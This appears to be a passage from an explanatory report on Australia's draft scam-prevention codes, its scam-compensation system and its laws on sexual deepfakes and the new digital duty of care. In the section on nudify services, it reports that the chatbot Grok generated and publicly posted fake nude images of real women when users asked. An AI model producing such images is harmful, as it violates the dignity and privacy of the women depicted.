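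Platforms must suspend an ad while they investigate it, so the lack of a removal deadline matters less for ads than for unpaid posts. During an investigation, which can last up to 28 days, the platform must limit how widely an unpaid post appears and take reasonable steps to attach a warning, but some people may still see it. A deepfake video that spreads through ordinary posts could therefore stay online for weeks, although the platform must remove it as soon as practicable once it identifies the scam.

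Messaging services need not decrypt messages, but Australian Treasury expects them to look at metadata (information about who contacts whom and when), device details and user reports. A new account that contacts hundreds of strangers would stand out, but a scammer who talks to one victim for weeks, as in romance-baiting, would look much like any other user.

Under the explanatory statement, a company should also treat information held by one of its services as known to the others. The scammers in the fake-economist scheme used Facebook and WhatsApp, both owned by Meta, so a confirmed scam ad on Facebook should lead Meta to examine the WhatsApp accounts behind it. But this expectation is not in the draft code itself, and the statement's most detailed guidance covers services that people use through a single account, whereas people often use Facebook and WhatsApp through separate accounts.

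### Whose likeness the code protects

The draft would require each regulated company to protect its own brand and "likeness", but not anyone else's. A bank would have to tell customers which channels it uses, monitor the internet for impostors and promptly ask websites to remove material that impersonates it. Meta would have to do the same for scammers posing as Meta. No company would owe this duty to Forrest, or to Stephen Koukoulas, the economist who complained that Meta would not remove fake videos of him.

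People like them would have to rely on the general advertising duties. The explanatory statement suggests that platforms could scan ads for deepfakes and check the public figures named in ads against earlier user reports of ads featuring them. The second check is probably more useful, because legitimate advertisers also use AI images and a scammer can put an invented quotation beside a real photograph. However, both are only examples of what a platform's monitoring "could include", so a platform might do neither and still argue that its systems were reasonable.

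The reporting duties may offer more. The draft requires platforms to accept reports from anyone, including people the scam didn't target, and to offer help from a human within a reasonable time. An automated reply satisfies the 24-hour rule, so Koukoulas might get a prompt acknowledgement and nothing else. But if the person in a video tells the platform that the endorsement is fake, the platform will almost certainly have reasonable grounds to suspect a scam. It must then suspend the ad, and if it doesn't, the ACCC could seek a penalty.

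### False positives, privacy, cost and vague standards

The duty to suspend suspected ads will lead platforms to suspend some honest businesses' ads. A small retailer that loses its advertising for four weeks before Christmas may not recover the lost sales. Platforms must weigh the harm to the advertiser, as a bank must when it freezes an account, but they have little room to keep a doubtful ad running because suspension is compulsory once the grounds for suspicion exist. A quick way for advertisers to prove their identity and challenge a suspension would protect honest businesses better.

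Privacy is a stronger objection to the checks on ordinary users. The draft would require platforms to take reasonable steps to verify every new user's identity, and to refuse an account to anyone who does not satisfy them. Yet the explanatory statement says platforms need not collect identity documents or biometric data if they don't already do so. It is hard to see how a platform could establish who someone is without either, and some may settle for confirming an email address or phone number, which scammers can easily obtain. Australian Treasury (2026) asked in its consultation guide whether the drafts struck the right balance between effective regulation and privacy. The right balance for platforms may be to ask much more of advertisers, who are far fewer and pay to reach strangers, than of people who want to talk to their friends.

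Cost is a weaker objection. Treasury's estimate of the initial cost comes to about $5 million per platform, which is at most about 0.5% of annual revenue for any group large enough to be covered. Platforms could lose more than that in advertising income, but protecting income from scams is no reason to weaken the code.

In an American lawsuit over scam ads, Meta also argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). This argument has limited force against the Australian draft, which mostly requires reasonable systems, not perfect results. The duty to verify advertisers is stricter because it has no reasonableness qualification, but a platform has far more control over whom it accepts as a customer than over what its users write.

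Consumer groups worry that the standards are too loose. In a joint submission, Consumer Action Law Centre points out that platforms profit from their users, estimates that at least half a million Australians fall victim to scams each year, and warns that the country gets only "one go" at the framework. The draft gives them grounds for concern, because three provisions on how platforms must verify users and advertisers break off mid-sentence. The government was still seeking views on what to require. Until the final code fills these gaps, neither platforms nor victims can know which verification checks platforms must make.

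Singapore's new code is more specific. Chee (2026) reports in *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code* that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must verify advertisers' identities and block ads for unlicensed financial services by 31 January 2027, or face fines of up to S$1 million. Australia's maximum penalties are much higher, but a regulator can more easily enforce a modest fine for an ad for an unlicensed service than a large one for an unreasonable system.

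Australia could set firm deadlines for platforms to suspend an ad once a reliable source, such as the National Anti-Scam Centre or the person in the video, has reported it as a scam. The platform would have little left to investigate, so a one-day deadline, for example, would put few honest advertisers at risk.

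## How victims claim compensation and how losses are divided

Treasury's *AFCA to handle external disputes over scam losses* (2026) describes the complaints system as a way for scam victims to seek redress from businesses that fail to meet their SPF obligations and cause a loss. A claim therefore depends on whether the business breached a duty and whether the breach contributed to the loss, not just on whether the victim was deceived.

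Some breaches don't contribute to anyone's loss. If a platform's senior officer certifies its anti-scam policies a month late, the platform has broken the law, but the delay did not cause anyone to see a fake investment ad. If the platform sold the ad without checking the advertiser's licence, the breach is obviously connected to the victim's loss. Many cases will fall in between. A bank that gave only a vague warning, for example, could argue that the customer would have ignored a clear one.

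Much of the procedure is unfinished. AFCA consulted on draft rules for scam complaints in September 2026 and expects to publish the final version in early 2027, shortly before it starts accepting these complaints. Treasury has published proposals for dividing losses, but the government has not yet made them law.

### Complaining to the businesses

A victim should first contact the bank that sent the money, because a recall can work only while the money is still in the receiving account. The draft bank code sets no fixed deadline for the bank to request a recall. In their joint submission, Consumer Action Law Centre and its partners ask that the victim's bank be required to make the request within one hour, and the receiving bank to return whatever is left within 24 hours. A report to Scamwatch may help investigators, but it does not start a claim.

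A claim begins with internal dispute resolution (IDR), in which a business considers a complaint against itself. A scam may involve a platform, a phone company and two banks, each with evidence about only its own part. Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) proposes that each business assess its own compliance, share relevant information and agree with the others on how to settle the complaint. Each business at fault would then pay its share directly to the victim. Some companies are developing a central system to coordinate these complaints, but the government does not plan to make joining compulsory.

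Consumer groups want a single body that every regulated business must join, so that victims complain once and receive one answer. Otherwise, they argue, victims will have to repeat their story to each company and then act as "debt collectors" to get the full amount. This is a real risk when businesses pay separately, because a platform that pays late leaves the victim out of pocket even if the banks pay promptly.

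At this stage, a victim should need to show only that the scam happened and how much they lost, since each business checks its own compliance. But a victim who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know what the business did. The written statement of compliance is meant to help with this, but the business would choose what to include and has money at stake. Consumer groups want the statement to set out the timeline, the alerts and warnings, any attempt to recover the money and the reasons for refusing compensation.

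Treasury's May draft would have allowed a simpler statement when a business resolves a complaint within five days. This makes sense if the victim gets everything back, but is riskier if someone under financial pressure accepts half the money in the first week without seeing the evidence. The consumer groups want to allow simpler statements only after full reimbursement, and to ban confidentiality clauses in settlements. The duty to provide statements is still on hold.

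### Taking the complaint to AFCA

A victim who is unhappy with the result can complain to AFCA for free. Under the draft rules, AFCA could start investigating immediately if the businesses have finished internal dispute resolution, and would otherwise generally give them up to 30 days to finish it.

AFCA must receive the complaint within six years of when the victim knew, or should have known, about the loss, or within two years of the business's internal dispute resolution response, whichever deadline comes first. Someone who discovers a scam in July 2027 and receives a refusal that September would have until September 2029. AFCA could accept a late complaint in special circumstances. If several businesses respond on different dates, the victim may have several deadlines.

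AFCA could consider only activity or conduct from 31 March 2027 onwards, so it could be limited to part of a scam that began earlier. *AFCA Proposes AUD 1.26 Million Scam Cap as Rules Consultation Opens* (Chmiel, 2026) reports AFCA's example of a victim who sees an ad in January 2027, takes a scam call in February and transfers money in April. The new rules could cover the transfer but not the ad or the call. AFCA might still be able to examine a bank's earlier conduct under its existing rules, but it could not do this for a platform that joined AFCA only because of the SPF.

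AFCA would help victims identify the businesses involved. It could add a business to a complaint at any stage, or ask for documents from a business that is not a party. If a business withheld important information without a reasonable excuse, AFCA could assume the information would have counted against that business. This power could be particularly useful against platforms, because a victim may have no copy of an ad that has since disappeared.

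AFCA has little experience of complaints against several businesses at once. Chmiel reports that it joined an additional firm in only 1.3% of complaints in 2025–26. It also gained 114 new members under the SPF before the September deadline (Libatique, 2026, *The scam liability framework brokers cannot afford to ignore*). AFCA was already busy, with 119,949 complaints in 2025–26, including 6,706 about scams (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*).

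AFCA would apply its usual fairness test, taking into account the Act, the codes, the rules, good industry practice and its earlier decisions. This test covers more than whether a business breached its code. Consumer groups give the example of a scammer who manipulates someone into taking out a loan that the bank should have refused under responsible lending laws. AFCA could consider the lending failure as well as the bank's scam controls.

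Treasury expects the codes to be AFCA's main benchmark and says the SPF will take priority over other frameworks, including the ePayments Code. The consumer groups object, with good reason. The ePayments Code can require a bank to refund an unauthorised transaction even if its fraud controls were sound. If the SPF took priority, a bank might argue that it owed nothing because it had taken reasonable steps. Mr T, who recovered his money from HSBC under the Code, could have been worse off. Treasury may not intend this result, but the final rules should state that the Code's protections remain. Financial Rights Legal Centre (2025) asked for a similar assurance before Parliament passed the Act.

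The draft rules would limit what AFCA can award:

| Type of loss | Maximum award | Limit applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct financial loss | $1,263,000 | Each scam |
| Indirect financial loss | $6,300 | Each business |
| Non-financial loss, such as distress | $12,600 | Each business |
| Legal, professional and travel costs | $5,000 | Each business |

AFCA will adjust these amounts for inflation in January 2027. The limit for direct losses is twice the current limit of $631,500. The increase would help a small number of people with large losses, since only 42 scam complaints in 2025–26 sought more than the current limit.

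Victims whose losses exceed the new limit could generally not complain to AFCA, even though someone who lost slightly less than $1,263,000 could recover all of it. The draft does not let victims give up part of a claim to get under the limit, so a family that lost $2.5 million, like the one in CHOICE's report, would have to go to court.

As now, an AFCA decision would bind the businesses only if the victim accepts it, and a victim who rejects it could still sue. AFCA would name the businesses in its published decisions. It can already name banks that fail to comply with a decision, according to HWL Ebsworth.

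### The telecommunications ombudsman and ASIC's oversight

Phone customers are used to taking complaints to the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman (TIO). Information Age's *Scammed?* reports that the TIO also receives more than 50 complaints a month about digital platforms. AFCA will be the only external body for SPF complaints about phone companies, but if a scammer takes over a customer's number, the customer may want compensation for the stolen savings and also have a dispute about the phone service.

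AFCA and the TIO have made an agreement that deals with this overlap. Libatique (2026), in *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus*, describes it as a complaints framework that could reshape how responsibility for scam losses is allocated. That probably overstates its effect, because the two bodies can agree on who handles a case but cannot change the duties Parliament gave phone companies. The agreement will be most useful if victims don't have to work out for themselves which body to go to.

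ASIC, which oversees AFCA, is also updating its guidance to reflect AFCA's new role. It published a draft on 27 October 2026 and took comments until 24 November. According to Martin, this is the first substantive update since AFCA began in 2018. The draft removes material that duplicates AFCA's own rules and separates legal requirements more clearly from ASIC's expectations. Victims are unlikely to notice a difference, because ASIC's core expectations are unchanged. AFCA's scam rules, which need ASIC's approval to take effect, matter much more to them. ASIC may revise its guidance again once those rules are final.

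### Suing for damages

A victim can also sue. Treasury confirms in its explanatory statement on the draft codes that consumers may be able to seek compensation through the courts for a breach of a code. The victim would have to prove the breach, the loss and the connection between them on the balance of probabilities. AFCA's limits on awards would not apply. Damages claims under the Competition and Consumer Act generally must be brought within six years.

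A court can order a business to hand over records, but reaching that stage is expensive, and a victim who loses may have to pay part of the other side's legal costs. For someone who has lost $80,000, AFCA is almost always the better choice. Court makes more sense for people whose losses exceed AFCA's limit, or for a large group who lost money through the same failure and can share the cost.

### Treasury's proposals for dividing losses

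Treasury's May 2026 position paper proposes that businesses in breach of their SPF duties share the loss equally. If two are at fault, each would pay half, even if one behaved much worse. They could agree on a different split in exceptional circumstances, for example if they all accept that one played a larger part.

This differs from AFCA's current power to divide liability between banks in proportion to their responsibility. A proportionate split is fairer between businesses, but they may spend months arguing over whether one was 30% or 40% responsible. Treasury prefers equal shares because they avoid most of that argument.

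Under equal shares, a bank that is clearly at fault would pay the whole loss if no other business was, but only a quarter if AFCA found three others in breach. The bank therefore has a strong reason to help uncover other businesses' failures, and a reason to delay its own settlement until it knows how many others will contribute.

Consumer groups support equal shares as a starting point, but want businesses to pay the victim first and argue about any adjustment later. This would prevent disputes over percentages from delaying payment, but would not help when businesses deny any breach. In 2025, the Financial Rights Legal Centre proposed that at least one business in breach compensate the victim in full and then recover contributions from the others. Businesses, rather than the victim, would then have to pursue anyone who paid late.

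Under Treasury's proposal, businesses outside the SPF would not count when dividing a loss. If a romance scam started on a dating app and only the receiving bank breached the SPF, the bank would pay the whole loss. Banks may reasonably resent paying for a dating company's failure, but reducing the bank's share would leave the victim to bear the rest, even though the bank had broken the law.

Treasury proposes automatic reimbursement for verified losses below $3,000, whether or not anyone breached a duty. Most scam complaints in Australia involve losses of this size, but they account for a small fraction of the money lost. Investigating these complaints could cost more than refunding the losses. Treasury also asked whether businesses should be able to deduct an excess, as insurers do, but did not suggest an amount.

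None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The August Rules contain no formula for dividing losses, no $3,000 threshold and no excess. The $3,000 refund may also not be "automatic", because the government plans to put it in guidance. Treasury's (2026) statement on the draft Rules explains that businesses must "have regard to" the prescribed complaint processes and guidelines on dividing liability, so a business could consider the guidance and still refuse to pay. AFCA would take the guidance into account if the victim complained, but the proposal is meant to make that complaint unnecessary.

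### An invented case

In May 2027, Joan, a retiree, sees a social media ad in which a deepfake of a well-known economist recommends an investment fund. She leaves her phone number, and an overseas scammer calls her from a faked number that appears to belong to an Australian company. She transfers $80,000 from Bank A to a mule account at Bank B. By the time she realises what has happened, the money has gone.

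Bank A asked Joan about the payment and warned her clearly about fake investment funds, so we assume it met its duties. The other three businesses may not have met theirs. The platform may have failed to check the advertiser's licence, the phone company may have carried the call without verifying the number, and Bank B may have ignored earlier reports about the mule account.

The table applies Treasury's proposed equal split to four possible findings. The amounts are illustrative and rounded to the nearest dollar, and AFCA could reach a different result.

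| Finding | Platform pays | Phone company pays | Bank A pays | Bank B pays | Joan bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody breached a duty | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Only Bank B did | $0 | $0 | $0 | $80,000 | $0 |
| The platform, phone company and Bank B all did | $26,667 | $26,667 | $0 | $26,667 | $0 |
| The same three did, but AFCA makes Joan bear a quarter | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

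In the first outcome, Joan loses everything even though she did nothing unusual. What a victim recovers therefore depends on how well other people did their jobs, which she could not have known when she paid. In the second outcome, Bank B might argue that the scammers would have used another mule account if it had closed this one. Treasury wants to avoid long disputes of that kind, but its paper does not explain how closely the breach must be connected to the loss.

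The last outcome is possible because AFCA can consider Joan's own behaviour. In Treasury's *Interview with Melissa Clarke, AM, ABC Radio National* (2026), the Assistant Treasurer, Daniel Mulino, gave a bank's warning as an example of what AFCA might consider. The one-quarter reduction is invented, since neither the government nor AFCA has published a scale. It is debatable whether Joan should bear that much if the scammer had coached her to expect the warning.

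Timing could also change the result. If Joan had seen the ad and taken the call before 31 March 2027 but sent the money in April, AFCA could not hold the platform or the phone company responsible for that earlier conduct under the new rules. Bank B would presumably have to pay the full amount if it was at fault. If it was not, Joan would have no SPF claim against the platform or the phone company either.

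If Joan had sent only $2,400, under Treasury's proposal she would get it all back once she showed that the scam was real, even if nobody had breached a duty. If the four businesses split the loss equally, each would pay $600. If it were split by sector, the platform and the phone company would pay $800 each and the two banks $400 each. Treasury's wording is unclear about which split would apply. With an illustrative excess of $100, Joan would receive $2,300. But unless the government adopts the proposal, she would have to pursue the $2,400 in the same way as the $80,000.

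The proposal would also treat people on either side of the threshold very differently. Without a breach, someone who lost $2,900 would get everything back and someone who lost $3,100 would get nothing. Refunding the first $3,000 of every verified loss would remove this problem, although it would cost businesses more.

### Whether to refund victims without a breach

Before Parliament passed the Act, CHOICE proposed that victims should normally get their money back and that businesses should then divide the cost among themselves. The consumer groups' 2026 submission focuses on a more modest demand, an automatic refund for losses under $10,000, and opposes any excess. If businesses did not pay voluntarily, AFCA could charge them higher fees for small complaints, or the government could fund the refunds through an industry levy.

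The best argument for refunds is that few victims make a formal complaint. If half a million Australians fall victim to scams each year, as the consumer groups estimate, AFCA received roughly one scam complaint for every 75 victims in 2025–26. Many of the others lost small amounts or settled with their bank, so this ratio is not a precise measure of injustice. But it suggests that a right victims can use only by complaining will help only a minority of them. AFCA told CHOICE that the laws available to scam victims are insufficient.

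The groups also describe Neville and Lillian, a couple in their eighties who lost about $100,000 after scammers gained access to their computer. The scammers made more than 100 transactions in 48 hours. The couple's bank did not intervene until a receiving bank alerted it, and it recovered $11.20. AFCA found in the bank's favour, and the couple may lose the family farm.

That account strongly suggests that the existing rules were inadequate, but it does not prove that refunds should be automatic. The draft bank code would require banks to look for patterns such as more than 100 transactions in two days, so a properly enforced SPF might have given the couple a strong claim. A $10,000 threshold would not have covered their loss.

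The government argues that stopping scams across all three sectors should be the priority. Mulino told ABC Radio that Australia should not give criminals a reason to see it as a "soft target", and Gilbert + Tobin similarly warns that reimbursement could create a "honeypot". Refunds would attract more scams only if they made victims less careful, made businesses less vigilant or encouraged people to invent claims, because a refund does not by itself increase what a scammer earns from a genuine victim.

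There is little evidence that refunds would make people careless. The victims in Commonwealth Bank's research who paid despite suspecting fraud had no general right to a refund, so expecting one is unlikely to explain their behaviour. Mulino also doubted that people would become "blasé", pointing out that most would not know about the arrangements until after a scam, and that even refunded victims would go through a lot of stress.

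False claims are a better reason for caution. Consumer groups say fraudulent claims remain rare in Britain, where banks must refund much larger losses. But figures on false claims exclude undetected ones, and an automated refund for small losses would involve fewer checks than a large claim. A criminal group that got 100 false claims of $2,900 past those checks would collect $290,000. Businesses could reduce this risk by checking whether the claimant has links to the receiving account and whether other people have reported that account. An excess would reduce the risk much less, because false claimants would still profit, and it would leave every honest victim with a loss.

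Refunds would also give businesses a stronger financial reason to do more than a code requires. A business that pays only when it breaches the code has little such reason, but one that pays for every scam benefits from any measure that prevents losses. However, a business that did everything it reasonably could would still have to pay, and might respond by refusing customers or payments that seem risky.

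For larger losses, the government could instead presume that a business breached its duties unless the business proves otherwise. Bank B would have to produce its records or pay, so Joan would not have to discover what it knew about the mule account. A business that showed it had taken reasonable steps would owe nothing.

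## Sexual deepfakes: criminal offences, removal notices and the digital duty of care

The compensation system for scams offers little to someone shown in a fake nude image. Criminal law can punish whoever made or shared the image, and the eSafety Commissioner can order websites to take it down. Under the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026*, which Parliament passed on 25 November, online services will also have to reduce the risk of such images before a victim complains. That duty starts in late 2027, but the Commissioner already has new powers over nudify services, which are apps and websites that generate fake nudes of real people.

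### What the criminal offences cover

The main federal offence took effect in September 2024 under the *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*. It applies to anyone who uses a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material depicting an adult, knowing that the adult does not consent or being reckless about whether they do. The material can be a real recording or AI-generated. "Transmit" includes publishing, distributing and advertising, so the offence covers both posting an image on a public website and sending it to one person. The maximum penalty is six years in prison.

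Making a sexual deepfake of an adult is not a federal crime under that Act. Creation only makes the transmission offence more serious. A person who transmits an image they also made or altered faces up to seven years in prison. The Constitution helps explain the gap, because it gives the federal Parliament power over telecommunications but no general power over crime. Someone who uploads an ordinary clothed photo to a nudify website uses the internet, but has probably not transmitted sexual material.

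State law fills part of the gap. When the federal Act passed, Victoria was the only state that made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult. New South Wales and South Australia passed laws against doing so in 2025. The New South Wales law also covers sexually explicit audio made to sound like a real, identifiable person, so it can apply to a cloned voice without an image.

| Law | Making the image | Sharing the image | Maximum prison term |
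| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal | No separate offence | Offence | Six years, or seven if the sharer also made it |
| Victoria | Offence | Offence | Three years |
| New South Wales | Offence under the 2025 law | Offence | Three years |

Suppose a man in Melbourne runs a colleague's holiday photo through a nudify app and keeps the result on his phone. He has probably broken Victorian law but not the federal deepfake law. If he sends the image to a friend, he also commits the federal offence, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years in his case. If the friend forwards it, knowing or suspecting that the colleague did not consent, he commits a version of the offence with a six-year maximum. If the colleague is 17, both men are subject to the laws on child abuse material, which carry much heavier penalties and make it a crime simply to possess the image.

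The practical value of a creation offence is debatable. Police will rarely learn about an image that its maker has shown to nobody, and a broad offence could give teenagers criminal records for images they never shared. But unshared images can leak, and police sometimes find them while searching a phone for another reason. A creation offence lets police act then, without waiting for someone to post the image. It also helps when a victim can prove who made an image but not who uploaded it.

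William Yeates was the first person prosecuted under the federal offence. Such prosecutions depend on police connecting an account to a person, which is easier when the culprit is a classmate or former partner than when an anonymous user posts from overseas. Even a successful prosecution does not remove copies that other people have saved and reposted, so victims need the eSafety Commissioner to get those taken down.

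### Complaints and removal notices

The *Online Safety Act 2021* contains a civil scheme for what it calls image-based abuse, which is posting, or threatening to post, an intimate image without the consent of the person shown. The scheme covers altered and fake images as well as genuine ones. The person shown can complain to eSafety, the Commissioner's office, without first complaining to the platform or knowing who posted the image.

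eSafety often begins with an informal request, because many services will remove an intimate image once they know about it. If that fails, the Commissioner can send a removal notice to the platform, the company that hosts the website or the person who posted the image. The recipient generally has 24 hours to comply. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for ignoring a notice was $165,000 for an individual and $825,000 for a company. The new Act increases the penalties for platforms that fail to comply, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

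These notices meet the victim's most urgent need better than a prosecution does, because the Commissioner does not have to identify the person who made the image or prove anything beyond reasonable doubt. But a notice covers only particular material in a particular place, so if ten websites have copied the image, someone has to find all ten.

In sexual extortion, an offender threatens to send an intimate image to the victim's family or friends unless the victim pays or provides more images. Nudify tools make this easier by letting offenders threaten people who have never sent an intimate photo. AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026) reports that eSafety received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion between July and December 2025. Men aged 18 to 24 were the most affected group, and complainants named Instagram and WhatsApp most often. The complaint figure does not separate fake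 images from real ones, so it does not show how often offenders use fakes.

Extortionists tend to reuse the same scripts, and software that analyses language can recognise them. eSafety found that many platforms had declined to address serious gaps in their use of this software. Removal notices cannot fill those gaps, because they apply only after someone has posted the image, and by then the threat has done much of its damage.

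### The case against Antonio Rotondo

The Commissioner's case against Antonio Rotondo shows how the civil scheme works when someone refuses to cooperate. Rotondo posted deepfake sexual images of well-known Australian women on MrDeepFakes, a website devoted to such material. eSafety sent him a removal notice while he was living in the Philippines, and he replied that it meant nothing to him. The Federal Court ordered him to take the images down. Instead he emailed them to about 50 addresses, including media outlets, and in December 2023 the court fined him $25,000 for contempt.

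In September 2025 the court ordered Rotondo to pay a civil penalty of $343,500, and he later went to jail. The penalty showed that posting a deepfake can be expensive even without a criminal conviction, but it came almost two years after the contempt fine. It was payable to the government, so the women in the images received none of it.

MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after a company withdrew an essential service. The closure probably made far more images unavailable than any order against one user could have. People who run a website to publish sexual deepfakes will not care much about the law, but they still rely on ordinary businesses that take it seriously.

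### Nudify services and Grok before the new Act

eSafety had some success against nudify services even before Parliament gave it a specific power. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose services were attracting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. Students had used them to create fake images of schoolmates. By late November the company had withdrawn three services from Australia.

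That warning relied on industry standards that require online services to guard against child sexual abuse material, with penalties of up to $49.5 million. The legal basis was strong because the tools could generate fake nudes of children. It would have been weaker against a service that reliably refused photos of children, even though fake nudes also seriously harm adults.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos, and Grok published the results in public replies. eSafety announced an investigation in January after complaints about Grok rose from almost none to several within weeks. X then restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people.

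"Several" complaints is very few for a tool that anyone on X could use, which suggests that complaints are a poor measure of how many people a service harms. Many of the women may not have known the images existed. Others may have seen X delete one and decided there was no point in reporting it further. Removal notices could deal with individual pictures, but Grok could generate a replacement in seconds, so the only effective remedy was to change the tool.

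### Notices against nudify apps and websites

The new Act lets the Commissioner issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites designed or used "predominantly" to generate fake nude images. eSafety can now act against a service because of what it is for, without waiting for a particular victim or image.

The test covers either design or use, so a developer should not escape it by advertising a nudify app as a general photo editor. The Commissioner can still act if most people use the app to undress people in photos. This may be difficult to prove because the developer has the usage records, but advertisements, app-store descriptions and customer reviews will often make the purpose obvious.

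Grok would almost certainly fall outside this power, as would most chatbots and image editors, because people use them mainly for other things. This limit is sensible, since blocking a chatbot over one feature would affect millions of people who have never misused it. But the power therefore works best against small specialist services, and a company can avoid it by adding a nudify feature to a popular product. The wider duty of care will have to cover those companies.

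Enforcement against the specialist services will depend on other companies. The draft bill that the government published in September would let the Commissioner require app stores and search engines to remove nudify apps and websites, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. An anonymous operator overseas may ignore an Australian notice, but Apple and Google have Australian businesses to protect. The operator can return under a new name, and a determined user can get around a block. A 15-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate may be less determined, so the Act will still have achieved something if nudify services no longer appear on the first page of search results.

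The European Union has gone further by banning nudify apps outright. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner must find each service and send it a notice, so the power's effect will depend on how quickly the Commissioner can act against new ones.

### What the digital duty of care requires

The duty of care responds to a wider weakness in the older law. In *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the Office of Impact Analysis, which reviews the expected effects of government policies, cites an independent review that found the Online Safety Act had not kept pace with rapid changes online. The government published the duty's design in May 2026 and a draft bill in September. The House of Representatives passed the bill in October with 23 amendments. The government needed the Greens' support in the Senate, and it agreed to further changes the day before the final vote.

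Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that the duty will take effect in a year and replace a patchwork of codes. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) says the September draft would have replaced the standards that eSafety used against the British nudify company. If the Act does too, those standards will need to stay in force until the duty begins, or there will be a gap in protection against tools that the nudify notices do not reach.

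**Services covered.** The duty applies to online services including social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Including chatbots is especially important for deepfakes because the duty then covers the company that generates an image as well as the one that hosts it. Low-risk services are exempt. The communications minister, Anika Wells, gave the examples of a café's and a bookkeeper's website (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). A small nudify website should not be exempt, because its risk has little to do with its size.

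A service must take reasonably practicable measures to provide a safe online environment. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) explains that this means one in which Australians are "protected from seriously harmful material and conduct". Sexual deepfakes fit naturally within that description. Because the measures need only be reasonably practicable, a fake nude on a platform does not by itself prove a breach. Whether there is a breach will depend on whether the platform could have done more without unreasonable difficulty.

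The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discussed privacy and cost among the matters that bear on this judgment. Both could affect how it applies to deepfakes. A platform can cheaply stop an image generator from undressing people in uploaded photos, but inspecting every image that users send each other would cost more and intrude further on privacy.

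**Risk assessments.** Services must assess their risks every year, including those from addictive features, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). For an image generator, a useful assessment would cover whether users can upload a stranger's photo, what happens when they request nudity and how easily they can get around a refusal by rewording the request. A company that never checked these things would struggle to argue that the resulting abuse was unforeseeable. A feature released the week after an assessment could cause great harm before the next one, so a company that took the duty seriously would test it before release.

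Many of the Act's other requirements have little to do with deepfakes. For example, social media platforms must let users turn off algorithmic feeds, and AI chatbots must not build emotional intimacy with children. Turning off the feed might protect some users from seeing abusive images, but it doesn't help the people depicted in them.

A company that breaches the duty faces a fine of $109 million or up to 5% of its global revenue. The government originally proposed a maximum of $109 million, and the Greens negotiated the increase. This greatly raises the maximum for the largest companies. For example, 5% of Meta's 2024 revenue would be about US$8 billion. Wells compared the new maximum with 3% in Canada and 6% in the European Union, and noted that European courts tend to impose less than the maximum.

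A fine set as a percentage of revenue means much less to an anonymous nudify operator that earns little and has no assets in Australia. Removal from app stores is probably a more serious threat.

### Whether the duty covers fraud

The digital duty of care probably does not cover fraud. The government describes it as applying to seriously harmful material and conduct, and the Senate committee's discussion of the bill's definitions of harm has no heading on scams. Parliament had also already created detailed scam duties for large platforms under the SPF, with their own regulator and complaints system, and it would be odd to duplicate them without saying so. Still, "seriously harmful" is broad enough that a lawyer might try to include a fake investment scheme that wiped out someone's savings.

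The choice between the two laws could matter for platforms that the SPF leaves out, such as dating apps, which the digital duty of care appears to cover. A dating app could breach that duty by failing to act when a scammer threatens to publish a fake nude of a victim, but probably not when the scammer persuades the victim to buy worthless cryptocurrency. The app would therefore have a stronger legal reason to look for extortionists than for romance scammers, although both use fake profiles and similar scripts.

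### Suing a platform

The Greens also secured a private right to sue, which Stan reports will let Australians bring claims, alone or as a group, against a platform that fails in its duty. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said the original plan focused on preventing harm and gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation afterwards (quoted in So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Aashish Srivastava of Monash University added that, with this right, people need not rely on the eSafety Commissioner to take up their case.

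The right could be valuable to someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, because neither a removal notice nor a civil penalty compensates them. But much of the public discussion has been about users who become addicted to social media or see harmful content. A woman whose photo someone feeds into a chatbot may never have used the service. The right won't help much against deepfakes unless it also covers non-users whom a service harms.

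She may also have to prove a particular kind of harm. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) refers to legal action over "recognised psychological harm". Australian negligence law has long distinguished a recognised psychiatric illness from ordinary distress, and courts may draw a similar line here. Someone who develops post-traumatic stress disorder after a deepfake spreads at work would then have a much stronger claim than someone who feels humiliated but does not become ill. That distinction would suit this kind of abuse poorly, because humiliation is usually its whole purpose.

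Causation could be another obstacle. If one company's tool generated the image, another's app carried it and a third's website published it, each can blame the others. A group claim by people harmed by the same feature might be easier, because it would focus on how the company designed the tool. Grok's public replies would have suited such a claim better than an image shared privately, since the same company ran the chatbot and the social network.

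People who cannot afford a lawsuit may be able to use a new complaints body. The Point's *Big Tech faces billion-dollar fines and lawsuits under sweeping safety reforms* (2026) reports that the deal included provisions for an independent ombudsman. Stan describes an external complaints body that will be faster than the courts. Such a body may be more useful to most deepfake victims than the right to sue, particularly if it can award compensation, as AFCA does for scams.

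### Too broad or too narrow?

Opponents argue that the duty will lead to censorship. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship", and the US ambassador, David Brat, said that vague harms backed by large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Digital Duty of Care* argues that a company that can be fined for leaving material up, but not for taking it down, will remove it whenever in doubt.

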